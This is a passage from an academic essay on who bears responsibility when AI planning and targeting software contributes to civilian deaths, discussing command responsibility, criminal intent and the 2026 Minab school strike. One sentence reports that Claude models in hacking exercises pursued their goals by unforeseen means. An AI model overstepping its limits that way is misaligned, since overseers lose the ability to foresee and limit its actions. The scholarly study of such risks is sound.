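The tracing condition requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system can both understand its capabilities and possible effects and see that others may rightly hold them to account for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe how a force could fail this test without anyone meaning harm. The programmers know the machine's limits but assume that commanders are responsible for its use. The commanders accept that responsibility but, for lack of training, overestimate the machine. No single person meets both parts of the condition, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say there is arguably a responsibility gap.

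The same could happen at the port if the engineers knew that their model rarely proposes waiting, but the commander assumed the list was complete. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that users have a duty to check, before depending on a system, whether it will let them do what they ought to do. They compare this to a pilot checking an aircraft's systems. Designers in turn must make such checks reasonably easy. For planning software, that could mean letting a commander see which drafts it dropped.

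Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, deny that cases like this leave a responsibility gap. Like Robillard, they hold that either someone is to blame, if only for an earlier failure, or the harm was an accident. They think the real problem is a "control gap", in which the causal control someone has falls short of the moral control they ought to have. Control gaps expose other people to unacceptable risks, so there is a duty to close them even if no one has been hurt yet.

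Their description seems to fit the port case better. Somebody put a commander in charge of software without explaining its known faults, and that is an ordinary failure with an identifiable source. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven are right that finding somebody to blame afterwards isn't enough. They want tracing to ensure that someone is able and motivated to prevent the harm, and a commander who thinks the list is complete has no reason to try.

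### The operator with the button

The operator of Simpson's imagined ship's gun approves its firing but has almost no control over it. The gun engages 1,000 targets in five seconds while the operator holds down a button. Simpson modelled it on the Phalanx, a gun that defends ships against missiles at ranges of 1.5 to 5.5 kilometres, but shortened the range to 500 metres or less. The gun stops if the operator releases the button, but a person takes roughly a quarter of a second to react, and in that time the gun engages another fifty targets.

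The operator therefore has some control over whether the gun fires, but none over what it fires at. If she lets go because one target looks wrong, she also leaves the ship undefended against the rest. Simpson doubts that she is responsible for the gun's mistakes in the way needed to hold her individually liable, even though she is formally responsible.

Guidance control helps explain why. The operator can't act on any fact about a particular target in time, so the process doesn't respond to reasons for sparing that target. It is more useful to look for responsibility in the earlier decision to switch on the gun, when someone had time to ask whether friendly aircraft or airliners were nearby. If the operator made that decision herself, she is responsible for it, but holding the button adds very little to her responsibility.

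Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, notes that operators of existing air-defence systems may have only seconds to authorise fire. Bode warns that these operators, like people who choose from a list of targets, can end up in what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", where others treat them as the main decision-maker although they had little influence. Bode prefers to describe agency as distributed between people and machines. That may describe the work accurately, but it doesn't settle who is responsible for it, because a machine can't be held responsible for its share.

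A commander with three options has far more control than the operator. She can reject one attack and order another, and she has at least a few minutes to think. The difference shrinks as the list gets longer and the time gets shorter. For any approval, it matters whether the person could have noticed a reason to refuse a particular item and whether she could have refused it without giving up everything else. If a single key approves forty targets at once, she can't refuse one without refusing them all. If she has three minutes and a summary that never mentions residents, she may be unable to notice a reason to refuse a target, even if she can remove any target from the list.

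### Extending a will or replacing it

Wood instead distinguishes systems that extend a person's will from systems to which people offload it. A system extends a person's will if that person has decided what to do, uses the system to do it, and knows it well enough to foresee and limit its likely results. People offload their will when they defer to a system's output instead of judging for themselves. Wood treats decision support as the typical example of offloading, but accepts that design and training can make it an aid to judgement.

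Wood argues that a weapon nobody can recall after launch may be under better human control than a list of targets that a person approves one by one. Wood's main reason is that a commander has to think about the targets, the bystanders and the limits before releasing a weapon, whereas with decision support the recommendation comes first and influences all the thinking that follows.

Wood considers the objection that somebody senior also sets the parameters of a decision-support system beforehand, and replies that humans get involved only after the system gives its decision. That is true of the officer who reads the recommendation, but the general who set the criteria was involved before the system ran. The same program can extend the general's will while replacing the officer's, so it makes little sense to classify it without saying whose will is in question.

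A commander might tell a target-ranking program to put buildings with confirmed rockets at the top and drop any within 200 metres of a school. When it sorts sixty buildings, she can compare any two to check whether it followed her rules. Used this way, the program carries out her intent. But if the developers chose the rules and she strikes the top ten because of their rank, the program has replaced her judgement about which buildings matter most.

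Drafting is harder to classify. Suppose the commander asks for a plan that stops the rockets and accepts some delay to protect civilians, and the agent returns three immediate attacks. She can see that it hasn't done what she asked. But much of a draft concerns things she has no view on yet, such as which road a convoy takes or what a unit does if it meets refugees. The agent can't replace her will on these points, because she hasn't formed one. It fills in the details, and they become her decisions only if she reviews them and could change them.

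An agent that acts can leave a commander more control than one that only advises. If she tells it to move forty lorries to a depot by Friday on two named roads, and it can't send any other order, it carries out a decision she has already made. If she tells it to "keep the port supplied", it may choose which units go short and which convoys travel without an escort, and she may find out only afterwards. Wood's requirement that users foresee and limit the results separates these cases well. It also counts against giving a general-purpose agent broad access, since the Claude models in Anthropic's hacking exercises pursued the goals they were given by means that nobody had foreseen. Wood entirely excludes systems that keep learning in the field.

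### Accepting the menu

A defender of the no-gap view can grant most of this and still hold the commander responsible, because she freely chose to let a program narrow her options. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin. That person knows the result is random and can't blame the coin for it. Himmelreich's argument that commanders answer for the risks they take supports the same conclusion. Commanders have also always chosen from options prepared by human staffs and remained responsible for the result.

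The reply is strong when the commander knows that the software leaves things out, could refuse its options or ask for others, and chose to rely on it herself. It is weaker when she doesn't know about the omissions. A commander who thinks the list is complete hasn't knowingly accepted the risk that it isn't, unlike someone who tosses a coin knowing what each side stands for.

The layout of the software can also weaken the reply. Suppose approving the recommended attack takes one click, while rejecting it requires a written explanation and a call to a superior. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven list strong nudging alongside brainwashing among the influences that can stop a decision from being a person's own. The extra work is a far weaker influence than brainwashing, and it doesn't excuse a commander who kills eleven people to avoid it. But over hundreds of decisions it would probably lead to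 some approvals that nobody would have given otherwise, and whoever designed the screen shares responsibility for those. If an enemy has planted false records to make the software drop the option of waiting, the commander may reason well and still serve the enemy's purposes. She is then much less responsible for the result, unless she should have detected the deception.

Often a higher headquarters has ordered everyone to use the software, so the commander doesn't decide whether to rely on it. Simpson argues that commanders can even have a duty to follow its recommendations. Patients may reasonably refuse a treatment that no one can explain, even if it offers better odds, because the risk is theirs, but commanders impose risks on other people. If the armed forces know that the software achieves their aims better and puts fewer soldiers and civilians at risk, a commander must not give up those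 benefits just because no one can explain its recommendations. Simpson accepts that commanders would then lose praise for victories as well as blame for failures.

If commanders had such a duty, accepting the software's list of options would hardly be a free choice. But the duty depends on knowing that the software does better, including for civilians. The published trials of planning tools such as COA-GPT can't establish that, because they measured only speed or scores in simulated battles. A commander who has only those results is still free to reject the list, and she is responsible if she accepts it without asking a question that any competent officer would have asked.

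Even then, she is responsible for relying on the list and for the attack she picked from it, but not for everything that went into the list. In the six-hour example, she chose one of three attacks to carry out, but she didn't decide that the software would offer only attacks. If an engineer or a senior officer set it up that way and could have foreseen the danger, that person is also responsible. This doesn't reduce the commander's responsibility, because two people can each be fully responsible for failing to prevent the same deaths.

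## Whether a language model is like a human staff

A human staff would probably have given the port commander a short list too. Nobody excuses a commander because a major chose which three plans to present, so a defender of the no-gap view can ask why the port commander should be less responsible when a language model wrote the list.

I see no good answer to this for the commander's own decision. If she had the same evidence and the same time in both cases, she is equally responsible in both. But the major is also responsible for the list, and a model can't be. Any gap in responsibility is therefore more likely to be in the staff's part of the work than in the commander's.

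### What a commander gets from a staff

Human advisers also influence decisions. *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 62 US military cadets worked for three months in a simulated command centre, 21 with a human adviser and 41 with a humanoid robot. The cadets then had to trade soldiers' lives against civilians' in an imaginary war. The adviser recommended the option with the fewest deaths overall, which sacrificed all the civilians. Ten of the 21 cadets with a human adviser changed their answers, and so did 20 of the 41 with a robot. When the adviser then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of those 30 changed again.

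No group answered twice without advice, so some cadets may have changed their minds for other reasons. With so few cadets, the true difference between the advisers could also be as large as 25 percentage points in either direction. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that a machine's advice sways officers more than a colleague's does. A model differs from a human planner more in how many headquarters its selection of options affects. If a model never includes waiting as an option, the omission affects every headquarters that uses it, while the same omission by a planner affects only one.

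A commander can question both a staff officer and a language model, but only the officer is accountable for the answer. A major who says she looked for residents when she didn't has lied to a superior and knows she may be punished, whereas a model that produces the same sentence can't be.

Commanders also know roughly what their officers are good at, from the officers' training and from watching them work. *A Weapon is No Subordinate* (Spadaro, 2023) cites the point that military training relies on soldiers having common sense, a basic morality and the flexibility to apply general rules to new situations. A logistics officer asked about the law of sieges will normally say that she isn't a lawyer, but a model may answer as fluently as it would a question about fuel. Under the strict standard in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (Filler, 2026), commanders who can't explain when and why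 a system is reliable haven't earned the authority to delegate lethal action to it. Commanders could meet that standard more easily with a fixed search template than with an open chat window.

A language model has no promotion to seek, so it seems to have less motive than a staff officer to tell a commander what she wants to hear. A major may leave out the option of waiting because the general hates delay. Bo, in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, quotes Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan on a targeteer who feels forced by the commander to give an unrealistic casualty estimate. However, a commander who knows that her air planner always favours air strikes can allow for it, whereas she may know nothing about the training, instructions and scoring of plans that gave a model its leanings.

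A language model differs most from a human staff after the strike. An inquiry can make the major explain why waiting wasn't on the list, and the army can discipline or dismiss her. The army can also retrain a model or switch it off, but Spadaro argues that reprogramming or deactivating a weapon hardly serves any purpose of punishment. This is slightly too strong, because switching a model off prevents it from doing further harm, which is one purpose of punishment. But it doesn't deter other models, and it leaves the victims' relatives without anyone who has to explain what happened.

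### The missing planner's share

Suppose a major at the port knew that another day of watching might reveal families, but omitted the option to wait because she wanted to please the general. The major is seriously to blame, and the commander has a partial excuse because a member of her staff misled her. Now suppose the software dropped the option because its scoring rule penalised delay. The commander sees the same three options for attack and has much the same excuse, but nobody has lied to her, so the major's share of the blame has to fall on somebody else or on nobody.

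The responsibility the major would have had doesn't automatically pass to the commander. As Oimann points out, an outcome has no fixed amount of responsibility to divide, so one person's share doesn't grow because another person is missing. The people who wrote the scoring rule may be to blame instead, but if they tested it carefully and had no reason to expect the problem, nobody is to blame in the major's place.

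Experiments suggest that ordinary people see the matter similarly. *Command responsibility in military AI contexts* (Oimann and Salatino, 2025) reviews several of them. In one, Kneer and Christen gave people in Japan, Germany and the United States a version of Sparrow's case in which an autonomous weapon commits a war crime. Japanese participants held the commander equally responsible whether the pilot was a human or a machine, while German and American participants held the commander more responsible when it was a machine. But participants assigned less responsibility to the commander who sent the machine than to a human pilot, and they were quite willing to hold the machine itself responsible.

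Oimann and Salatino infer that some of the pilot's responsibility does not pass to the commander, and they call this part "residual responsibility". In their view, commanders are responsible for deciding to use the machine, but nobody is fully responsible for what it then does. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks object to this kind of reasoning because they think it is wrong to measure blame in a case where no human acted by the blame a human would have deserved for doing the same thing.

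Their objection is persuasive for the dishonest major, since it would be odd to regret not having a liar to blame, but less so for a careless one. If an army gives her work to a model, some deaths that would have been her fault may still happen but be nobody's fault. The army also loses the prospect of blame, which gave her one reason to check the building twice.

A force could make using a model much more like relying on a human staff by having an officer adopt the model's list of options as her own. She would answer for the options on it and for any she should have added, and the commander could question her like any other staff officer. But unless she had the time and authority to change the list, the force would only gain someone to blame.

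Human hierarchies already weaken people's sense of responsibility. In experiments by Caspar and colleagues, volunteers took turns as a commander, an agent or a victim, and the commander told the agent to give the victim painful shocks. Both commanders and agents had a weaker sense of having caused the shocks than when they chose and acted for themselves. In a later study, commanders rated their own responsibility higher when they gave the order to a robot than when they gave it to a person. These experiments studied orders to subordinates rather than advice to commanders, so they are only indirect evidence about a planning staff. Oimann and Salatino add that people can be responsible without feeling it. They worry more that superiors may hand tasks to machines to have something to blame.

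### Command responsibility

Command responsibility seems like the obvious legal remedy, because it already holds superiors responsible for what other people did. Spadaro describes three elements. There must be a superior and a subordinate. The superior must have known of the subordinate's crimes or, under the International Criminal Court's rule for military commanders, should have known of them. The superior must also have failed to take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish those crimes.

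The relationship between commander and subordinate depends on "effective control", the material ability to prevent or repress the subordinate's crimes, or to refer them to the authorities. Trial judges at the International Criminal Court defined it this way in the case of Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese militia leader whom appeal judges later acquitted. The trial judges looked for signs such as the power to give orders and to discipline or remove troops.

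Spadaro argues that a weapon can't be a subordinate in this sense because controlling a tool differs from controlling people, and a commander can't discipline a weapon or send it to court. The superior's liability also depends on the subordinate committing a crime with the required state of mind, which a machine can't have. Buchan and Tsagourias, who favour extending the doctrine, reply that a commander can withdraw an autonomous weapon or limit where it operates. Spadaro answers that this is true of every weapon. Buchan and Tsagourias also argue that the forbidden act should be enough without a guilty mind, since a superior can be liable even when a subordinate has an excuse such as diminished mental capacity. Spadaro considers such excuses exceptions, whereas no machine can form the intent.

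Spadaro's argument seems right as a reading of the present law, and planning software fits the doctrine even less well than a weapon does, because drafting options is not attacking anyone. If the port strike was a crime, the commander committed it by ordering it, whoever wrote the list. The doctrine would matter if a human planner had committed a crime, for example by hiding the families' presence so that the strike would kill them, and a superior had known and done nothing. If a model had done the planning instead, there would be no subordinate's crime for the superior to answer for.

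Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) argues that commanders often lack the technical expertise to anticipate how an autonomous system will behave, so the "should have known" test may assume more foresight than they have. But a commander can learn from failures without understanding the code. Spadaro accepts that the operator and the superior may both escape criminal liability for a first malfunction, though it puts them on notice. If operators knowingly go on using a faulty system in ways that amount to war crimes, a superior who does nothing also becomes liable. The superior may have to take the system out of service. This depends on somebody recognising the first failure, and an option the model left out is harder to notice than a missile that hits a school.

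In *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, Scharf and Bazzy (2026) want courts to go further and treat decision-support systems as "digital subordinates". Their main examples are Israel's Lavender and Gospel. They also propose adapting accessory liability to cover people who knowingly rely on AI in ways that make unlawful outcomes more likely. They reject strict liability, which would punish people regardless of fault. The accessory liability proposal looks sounder because it depends on what a person knew. A program can't commit a crime, even if courts call it a subordinate. Spadaro argues that if courts stopped requiring a crime by a human subordinate, anyone nominally in control could become liable for negligence, contrary to the principle that nobody should be punished without fault.

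Oimann is more open to the doctrine of command responsibility. *Why Command Responsibility May (not) Be a Solution to Address Responsibility Gaps* (Oimann 2023) examines whether the doctrine's requirement of control rules it out from the start. The later article by Oimann and Salatino concludes that the doctrine's theoretical basis is sound and that the practical concerns are serious but not decisive. Armies hold commanders responsible partly to make sure they supervise, and Oimann and Salatino think this purpose applies to machines too. That is a good reason to require commanders to supervise software, but a force can require this without calling the software a subordinate.

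### Intent and negligence

Prosecutors would therefore have to examine what the commander herself did and knew. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, most war crimes require intent and knowledge. If the case depends on what she expected to happen, the court's appeal judges require that she was virtually certain it would happen.

The crime of attacking civilians requires that she intentionally directed the attack at them, but she directed it at rockets. The crime of causing disproportionate harm requires that she knew the strike would do clearly excessive harm to civilians, and she didn't know the families were there. She may have been negligent in not asking, but negligence isn't enough for either crime.

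Even a known error rate may not be enough. Suppose she knew the software missed residents in 5 per cent of strikes. Ordering a strike without a further check might be reckless, but a 5 per cent chance is far from virtual certainty. Over 200 strikes, the chance of at least one miss is more than 99.99 per cent if the errors are independent. But a prosecutor normally has to prove the crime for a particular attack, and the chance for each attack is still 5 per cent.

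Some rules require a lower degree of fault. The First Additional Protocol requires certain grave breaches to be "wilful", which includes recklessness according to the Red Cross commentary. Bo expects cases involving AI to depend increasingly on whether people could foresee the risk and whether they failed to supervise. *Criminal Responsibility by Omission for Failures to Stop Autonomous Weapon Systems*, also by Bo, argues that in at least some cases people should be criminally responsible only if they could supervise, intervene and stop the attack. An officer with three minutes for each target may formally have that power but be unable to use it in practice.

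Spadaro notes that a state may be responsible for breaching the duty to take precautions even when there is no international crime. Armies can also punish negligence under their own military law, or remove a commander without a trial. Filler gives the example of a ship's captain who is asleep in her cabin when her crew negligently causes a collision. The US Navy relieves her because she is responsible for how the ship runs, even when she isn't on the bridge. An army could likewise remove a commander who let her staff rely on untested software, without proving that she meant to harm anyone.

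The comparison is weaker if a higher headquarters chose the software and told the commander that it had passed its tests. Captains don't choose all their officers either, but they can watch them work and take them off duty. The commander is in a similar position only if she can check the software and refuse to use it.

### Mistakes that already go unpunished

The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller thinks this shortage of criminal liability is not new. As Bo reports his argument, a soldier who attacks a vehicle, honestly but wrongly believing it is an enemy tank, commits no crime. Neither does a soldier whose normally reliable missile malfunctions and kills civilians. Heller holds that gaps in liability from autonomous weapons matter only if they are larger than those that exist when states use only human soldiers. He expects them to be smaller, because the weapons should misidentify fewer targets.

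Bo accepts that the gap exists but denies that it is inevitable. In Hathaway and Khan's account of human targeting, a strike can kill civilians while everyone involved feels blameless. The targeteer feels pressure from the commander, the commander believes the information was good, and everyone can blame flaws in the intelligence. Calling the result a mistake can hide failures that an army could have corrected. Bo also doubts that human and machine errors can be cleanly compared, because people and software now produce many errors together and reliable figures for human targeting errors are lacking. The Asser Institute's *Rhetoric and regulation* similarly warns that common measures of speed and accuracy can create misleading expectations about AI in war.

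Heller is right that the port strike might have gone unpunished with a human staff, so the lack of a conviction wouldn't show that the software had created a gap. But the comparison ignores how software could increase the proportion of wrongful deaths for which nobody is to blame, even if it made fewer errors. An officer who relies on the words "no sign of residents" in a summary she has good reason to trust makes an honest mistake. If a colleague carelessly wrote that sentence, the colleague is at fault, but if software wrote it, there may be nobody to blame.

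The number of strikes matters too. Suppose that one strike in 100 kills civilians and no one is liable. A force that goes from 30 strikes a day to 300 goes from about two such strikes a week to 21. To keep the weekly number at two, the software would have to cut the rate to one in 1,000.

When Bo replied to Heller in 2025, nobody had yet prosecuted a war crime committed with an autonomous weapon or an AI targeting system, so no court had tested either view.

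### What a log can establish

Software may at least make it easier to find out what happened. Filler argues that human decisions under stress have always been opaque, because fear, memory and time pressure shape them. An AI system can record the information it considered and the options it rejected, often more objectively than people can. On this view, these records make it easier to hold a commander to account. Few human staffs write down every plan they drop, so a record of rejected options is a real advantage.

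Filler distinguishes traceability, which means that investigators can reconstruct how a system reached its output, from accountability, which means that a particular person has to answer for the consequences. Filler holds developers responsible for design limits they could foresee and operators responsible for how they use the system, while commanders keep ultimate responsibility for authorising it. Filler considers trusting an algorithm without questioning it ethically no different from ordering fire on an unverified report.

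Oimann makes a related criticism of people who hope to close the responsibility gap by making the machine's workings visible. Tracing every link between cause and effect can identify who or what caused a death, but not who is morally responsible for it. Someone can cause a death without being to blame, and someone who didn't directly cause it may have had a duty to prevent it.

At the port, a good log might show that the software searched three weeks of video for rockets and never opened the housing records. It could also show a plan to wait that the software drafted and then dropped. If the software never drafted such a plan, investigators would have to notice that it was missing, then decide whether the commander, the officer who set up the search or the engineer who wrote the scoring rule should have noticed before the strike.

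## What the record of AI-supported strikes shows about responsibility

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, US missiles struck a primary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. As in the invented port strike, the planners apparently thought they were striking a military target, although their own side's files already contained the information that would have corrected them. Reporters have since reconstructed enough of what happened to ask what each person involved knew and could have done.

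### How the school stayed on the target list

The school building once belonged to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Satellite images from 2013 show a single compound, but by 2016 the building had its own entrance and a fence separated it from the base. The New Arab infers in *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) that the US military added the compound to its target database before the fence went up.

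The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) oversees that database, which dates from the 1980s, and staff still enter much of the information by hand. The Government Accountability Office criticised the system in 2020, and a replacement is years behind schedule. In 2019 an analyst noticed that the Minab site had changed and recorded this in a digital tool, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation. The tool was not linked to the target database. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected the entry.

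A US official gave a similar account in the Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026). The official said that one analyst had identified the building as a school as early as seven years before, but that the finding didn't spread widely enough among the military staffs and intelligence agencies to reach the people who developed the targets.

The no-strike list should have protected the school anyway. But Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, had sharply cut the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, an office that Congress ordered the Pentagon to create in 2022. Wes Bryant, a former branch chief there, told the Associated Press that the cuts ended the office's work updating the list, which people at the Pentagon already knew was out of date. The office was part of a wider programme in which planners would have mapped where civilians were before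 an attack. Allam (2026) reports in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* that the Trump administration ended the programme in 2025.

Officials later told Bloomberg that President Trump asked for an overwhelming air assault in the last days of February, which left less time to compile targets. Officers at Central Command produced the coordinates for the Minab strike from outdated DIA data, according to a New York Times report cited by Middle East Eye. The platform staff use to develop targets had alerts for old information that needed to be re-verified. Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that senior commanders bypassed these warnings and approved the strikes. Two of Cohen's sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets for the start of the war.

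Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether anyone asked the intelligence agencies for the optional vetting. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting on the first day of a campaign.

28 February was a Saturday, which is a school day in Iran. Bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9.40. When teachers at the school heard the news, they began phoning parents and asking them to collect their children. Some parents had already reached the school when the missiles hit the compound later that morning.

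The conflict-monitoring group Airwars later identified 157 of the dead by name. They included 123 children, none older than 13, as well as 26 school staff and five parents, each of whom also lost at least one child. Airwars puts the total between 157 and 168. Early reports gave higher minimums, with at least 165 in NHPR's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) and at least 175 in Turse's *Pentagon Report* (2026). Iranian state media gave 168 as the total killed, according to the Associated Press, but as the number of children killed, with 14 adults in addition, according to Cohen. Airwars's list of names is the best evidence because other people can check it.

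### The unpublished inquiry

Within a week, the first two stages of the military's damage assessment indicated that the United States had hit the school. In March the Pentagon opened a formal investigation under a general from outside Central Command. Investigators planned to interview everyone involved, from planners and commanders to those who carried out the strike. The general reportedly submitted the findings in April, but Central Command was still holding them in July. Central Command's own officers had produced the coordinates, so it was reviewing findings about its own conduct.

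The DIA almost always conducts a third-stage assessment after a notable strike, in which analysts review all the relevant intelligence. As of early July, nobody had ordered one for Minab. One of Cohen's sources said the Pentagon was "in damage control". A year earlier, a third-stage review had contradicted Trump's claim that US strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear capabilities, and the DIA's director later lost his job. A US official gave Cohen a more innocent explanation, saying that the independent investigation replaced the third stage and that its report needed further work because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps.

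The official's explanation could explain a slow inquiry, but not why the Pentagon couldn't publish an interim account of what it already knew. After an American missile killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021, the Pentagon took less than a month to admit responsibility and describe the operation. Prompt disclosure doesn't guarantee discipline, though, since the Pentagon later decided not to punish anyone for that strike.

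*Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that members of Congress demanded the findings on 13 July. About two dozen Democratic senators wrote to Hegseth, and the Republican senator Mike Rounds also said that Congress hadn't received enough information. ProPublica quoted the official reply that the investigation "will take as long as necessary". Trump conceded that old intelligence or a US mistake might have caused the strike, but doubted that any report could be conclusive. The Pentagon had still not released its findings in late September, and no public account names anyone it has disciplined.

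Outside bodies have reached conclusions sooner. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued in March that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. On 18 September a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime, because US forces aimed at the school building while aware of a substantial risk that it was civilian. The finding fits the reports of bypassed warnings, but the mission can't punish anyone, and a prosecutor would still have to show that recklessness is enough for the crime charged.

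### What Maven and Claude did at Minab

US forces used Maven in the campaign that included the strike, and Claude was part of Maven at the time. No public evidence establishes that either selected the school. The Decoder's statement that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day is disputed, and even if it is true, nobody has shown that the school was one of them.

*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) provides the best evidence against a large role for AI. Former officials and people familiar with the campaign told Albergotti that the compound was probably on a list the United States had built over decades. They said that AI mostly helped find unknown or moving targets, and that people normally reviewed fixed targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they are right, a naval base could have become a target without help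 from a language model.

Albergotti's sources spoke less than three weeks after the strike and partly described usual practice. In September, officials involved in the Pentagon's review gave Bloomberg an account with a different emphasis. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) relays their list of contributing causes, which includes overreliance on AI, flawed intelligence, old satellite images and staff cuts. The headline goes further than these findings because it names only AI.

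Both accounts can be true. Software may have played no part in putting the compound on the list, and staff may still have trusted it to do checks that used to take analysts hours. The officials who spoke to Bloomberg probably knew more, because they spoke after the investigators had done most of their work. But "overreliance on AI" could refer to a vision model, a ranking program, a language model or Maven as a whole, and each would raise different questions about who was at fault. It is also unknown whether Claude ever processed the file on the compound.

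Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since an internet search or a closer look at the images could have revealed the school. Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings. Albergotti's argument is plausible for a program told to search the internet or compare images. A language model that read only the target database would have found the site listed as a naval facility and would probably have repeated the error. Some targeting experts have since proposed an automatic check against services such as Google Maps, with a person reviewing any mismatch.

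The alerts in the target-development platform, however, reportedly worked as intended. They showed users that the information was old, and commanders went ahead anyway. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) similarly reports former officials' view that the AI-supported systems largely worked as programmed, while the people behind them may have been unable to keep up. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that the military was using these systems mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible. If so, the people who chose to use the systems this way are responsible for the resulting pace.

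### Who could have prevented the strike

The 2019 analyst knew that the site had changed and recorded the change. The analyst would be partly at fault only if he or she knew that the tool had no link to the target database and could easily have told someone who maintained it. No public evidence suggests this.

The managers of the database had more control, since they could have connected the tools or arranged for staff to copy findings across. They could have foreseen the danger without knowing about Minab, because target data for Syria in the mid-2010s was sometimes 10 or 20 years old and the Government Accountability Office had warned them about the system. They are responsible for leaving that risk in place, though how much they are to blame depends on the money and authority they had to fix it.

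Hegseth had the authority to keep the civilian-protection office at full strength, and anyone who stops updates to a no-strike list can foresee that it will omit some protected buildings. It is less certain that the cuts made a difference here, because the list was out of date before they happened and nobody has shown that the office would have reached this school in time. The clearest charge against Hegseth is that he increased the risk to civilians generally. Trump's reported demand for a larger opening attack raises a similar question, and the answer depends partly on whether anyone told him that staff hadn't finished checking the targets.

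The officers who produced the coordinates had less power. Albergotti notes that reviewers who had only outdated information would have had little reason to doubt that the area was military. But if the platform displayed its warnings to them, they did have a reason. Officers who then asked for a new check and were overruled have a good excuse, but those who clicked past the warning without telling anyone don't.

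On the reported facts, the senior commanders who bypassed the warnings meet both conditions. They could have delayed the strike or ordered a new check, and they had been warned that the information might be wrong. A check would probably have saved the school. The evidence was publicly available, including about 40 satellite images from the past 25 years that Human Rights Watch (2026) examined.

The commanders' best defence is that the warnings may have covered so many targets that they gave little information about this one. They might add that holding back part of the attack would have given Iran time to prepare. Both points have some force for a missile launcher that could drive away, but much less for a building that would still have been there the next day. The research group Forensic Architecture thinks the neighbouring base was probably administrative, in which case a day's delay would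 have made little difference to the attack. If the warnings covered hundreds of targets, the commanders had reason to expect several errors instead of one.

This judgement rests on anonymous sources, and the commanders have given no public account of their decision. The unpublished report may contain evidence in their favour, such as evidence that someone assured them a recheck had taken place.

The crews who launched the missiles are probably not to blame. They had control in the narrow sense that they could have refused to fire, but they had no reason to refuse unless someone had told them about the doubts. A crew launching a long-range missile at coordinates can't see the schoolyard.

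### A failure to enforce responsibility

In a responsibility gap, nobody meets both conditions. At Minab several people seem to have met them, most clearly the commanders who approved strikes despite the warnings. The case therefore doesn't support Matthias's claim that learning machines leave nobody with enough control, or Sparrow's claim that the machine's own choices come between the commander and the result. If the reporting is accurate, the main failure was an ordinary one in which people ignored a warning because they were in a hurry.

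Many people share the blame, which makes it harder to say how much each deserves. In March, people briefed on the inquiry told The New York Times (2026) that it had yet to establish why the old information was used and who had failed to verify it. But a military can find this out, because it knows who held each post and can order them to answer questions, as it has reportedly done. It can also act against a commander who overrode a warning before it settles everyone's share of the blame.

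Enforcement is missing. For the families, the effect so far is much the same as a responsibility gap, because nobody has explained to them why their children died. But the remedies are different. In a true gap, publishing a report would only confirm that nobody was responsible, and the military would have to change how it used the machine or stop using it. At Minab, the Pentagon could publish its findings and discipline people under rules it already has.

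A defender of the no-gap view can fairly cite Minab, but it is an easy case because the known failures would be familiar to a targeting officer from the 1990s. A small change would make it harder. Suppose the analyst's tool had been connected, and a language model had read the 2019 note but left it out of a summary that described the building as a confirmed naval facility. Suppose also that the screen showed no warning and the model had done well in its trials. The analyst would have done everything right, and the commander would have had little reason to look further. Responsibility would then depend on whether the people who approved the model should have expected it to omit such notes. Something like this may have happened in other strikes, but outsiders would need the military's records to find out.

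### The vehicle at Barisha

AI played a clearer part in an earlier strike. In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. About 300 metres away, a farm labourer named Barakat was on his way home from an olive press with two friends. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) reports that most US surveillance was aimed at the compound, and that Maven's computer vision detected a vehicle that people had missed. The ground commander called in an attack. Helicopters fired on the men, killing both friends and blowing off Barakat's right arm.

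Maven correctly detected a vehicle. Somebody then had to judge whether the people in it were a threat, and by Shabibi's account the commander decided to attack. Without Maven, the vehicle might have gone unnoticed and the men might have survived. The software therefore contributed to the deaths without making an error, and this detection would have counted as a success in a test of how accurately it detects vehicles.

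The commander could have held fire, at least in principle. Whether the commander should have known better depends on how much time there was, what the vehicle was doing and what anyone could see of the men inside. With a raid under way nearby, the commander may have had good reason to fear an attack, and this could then be an honest mistake for which nobody is to blame. Or the commander may have treated the detection as a sign of danger when it showed only that a vehicle was there.

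The public can't tell which of these is right. The military rejected Barakat's claim of harm and never released the results of a second review, which it opened after NPR investigated the strike. Maven's part became public only in 2026, through Katrina Manson's book on the programme. For more than six years, outside investigators would not have known to ask how the detection reached the commander or what it looked like on the screen. Such secrecy is also a failure of enforcement, and it prevents outsiders from ruling out a real gap.

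### Civilian harm in Somalia after Maven

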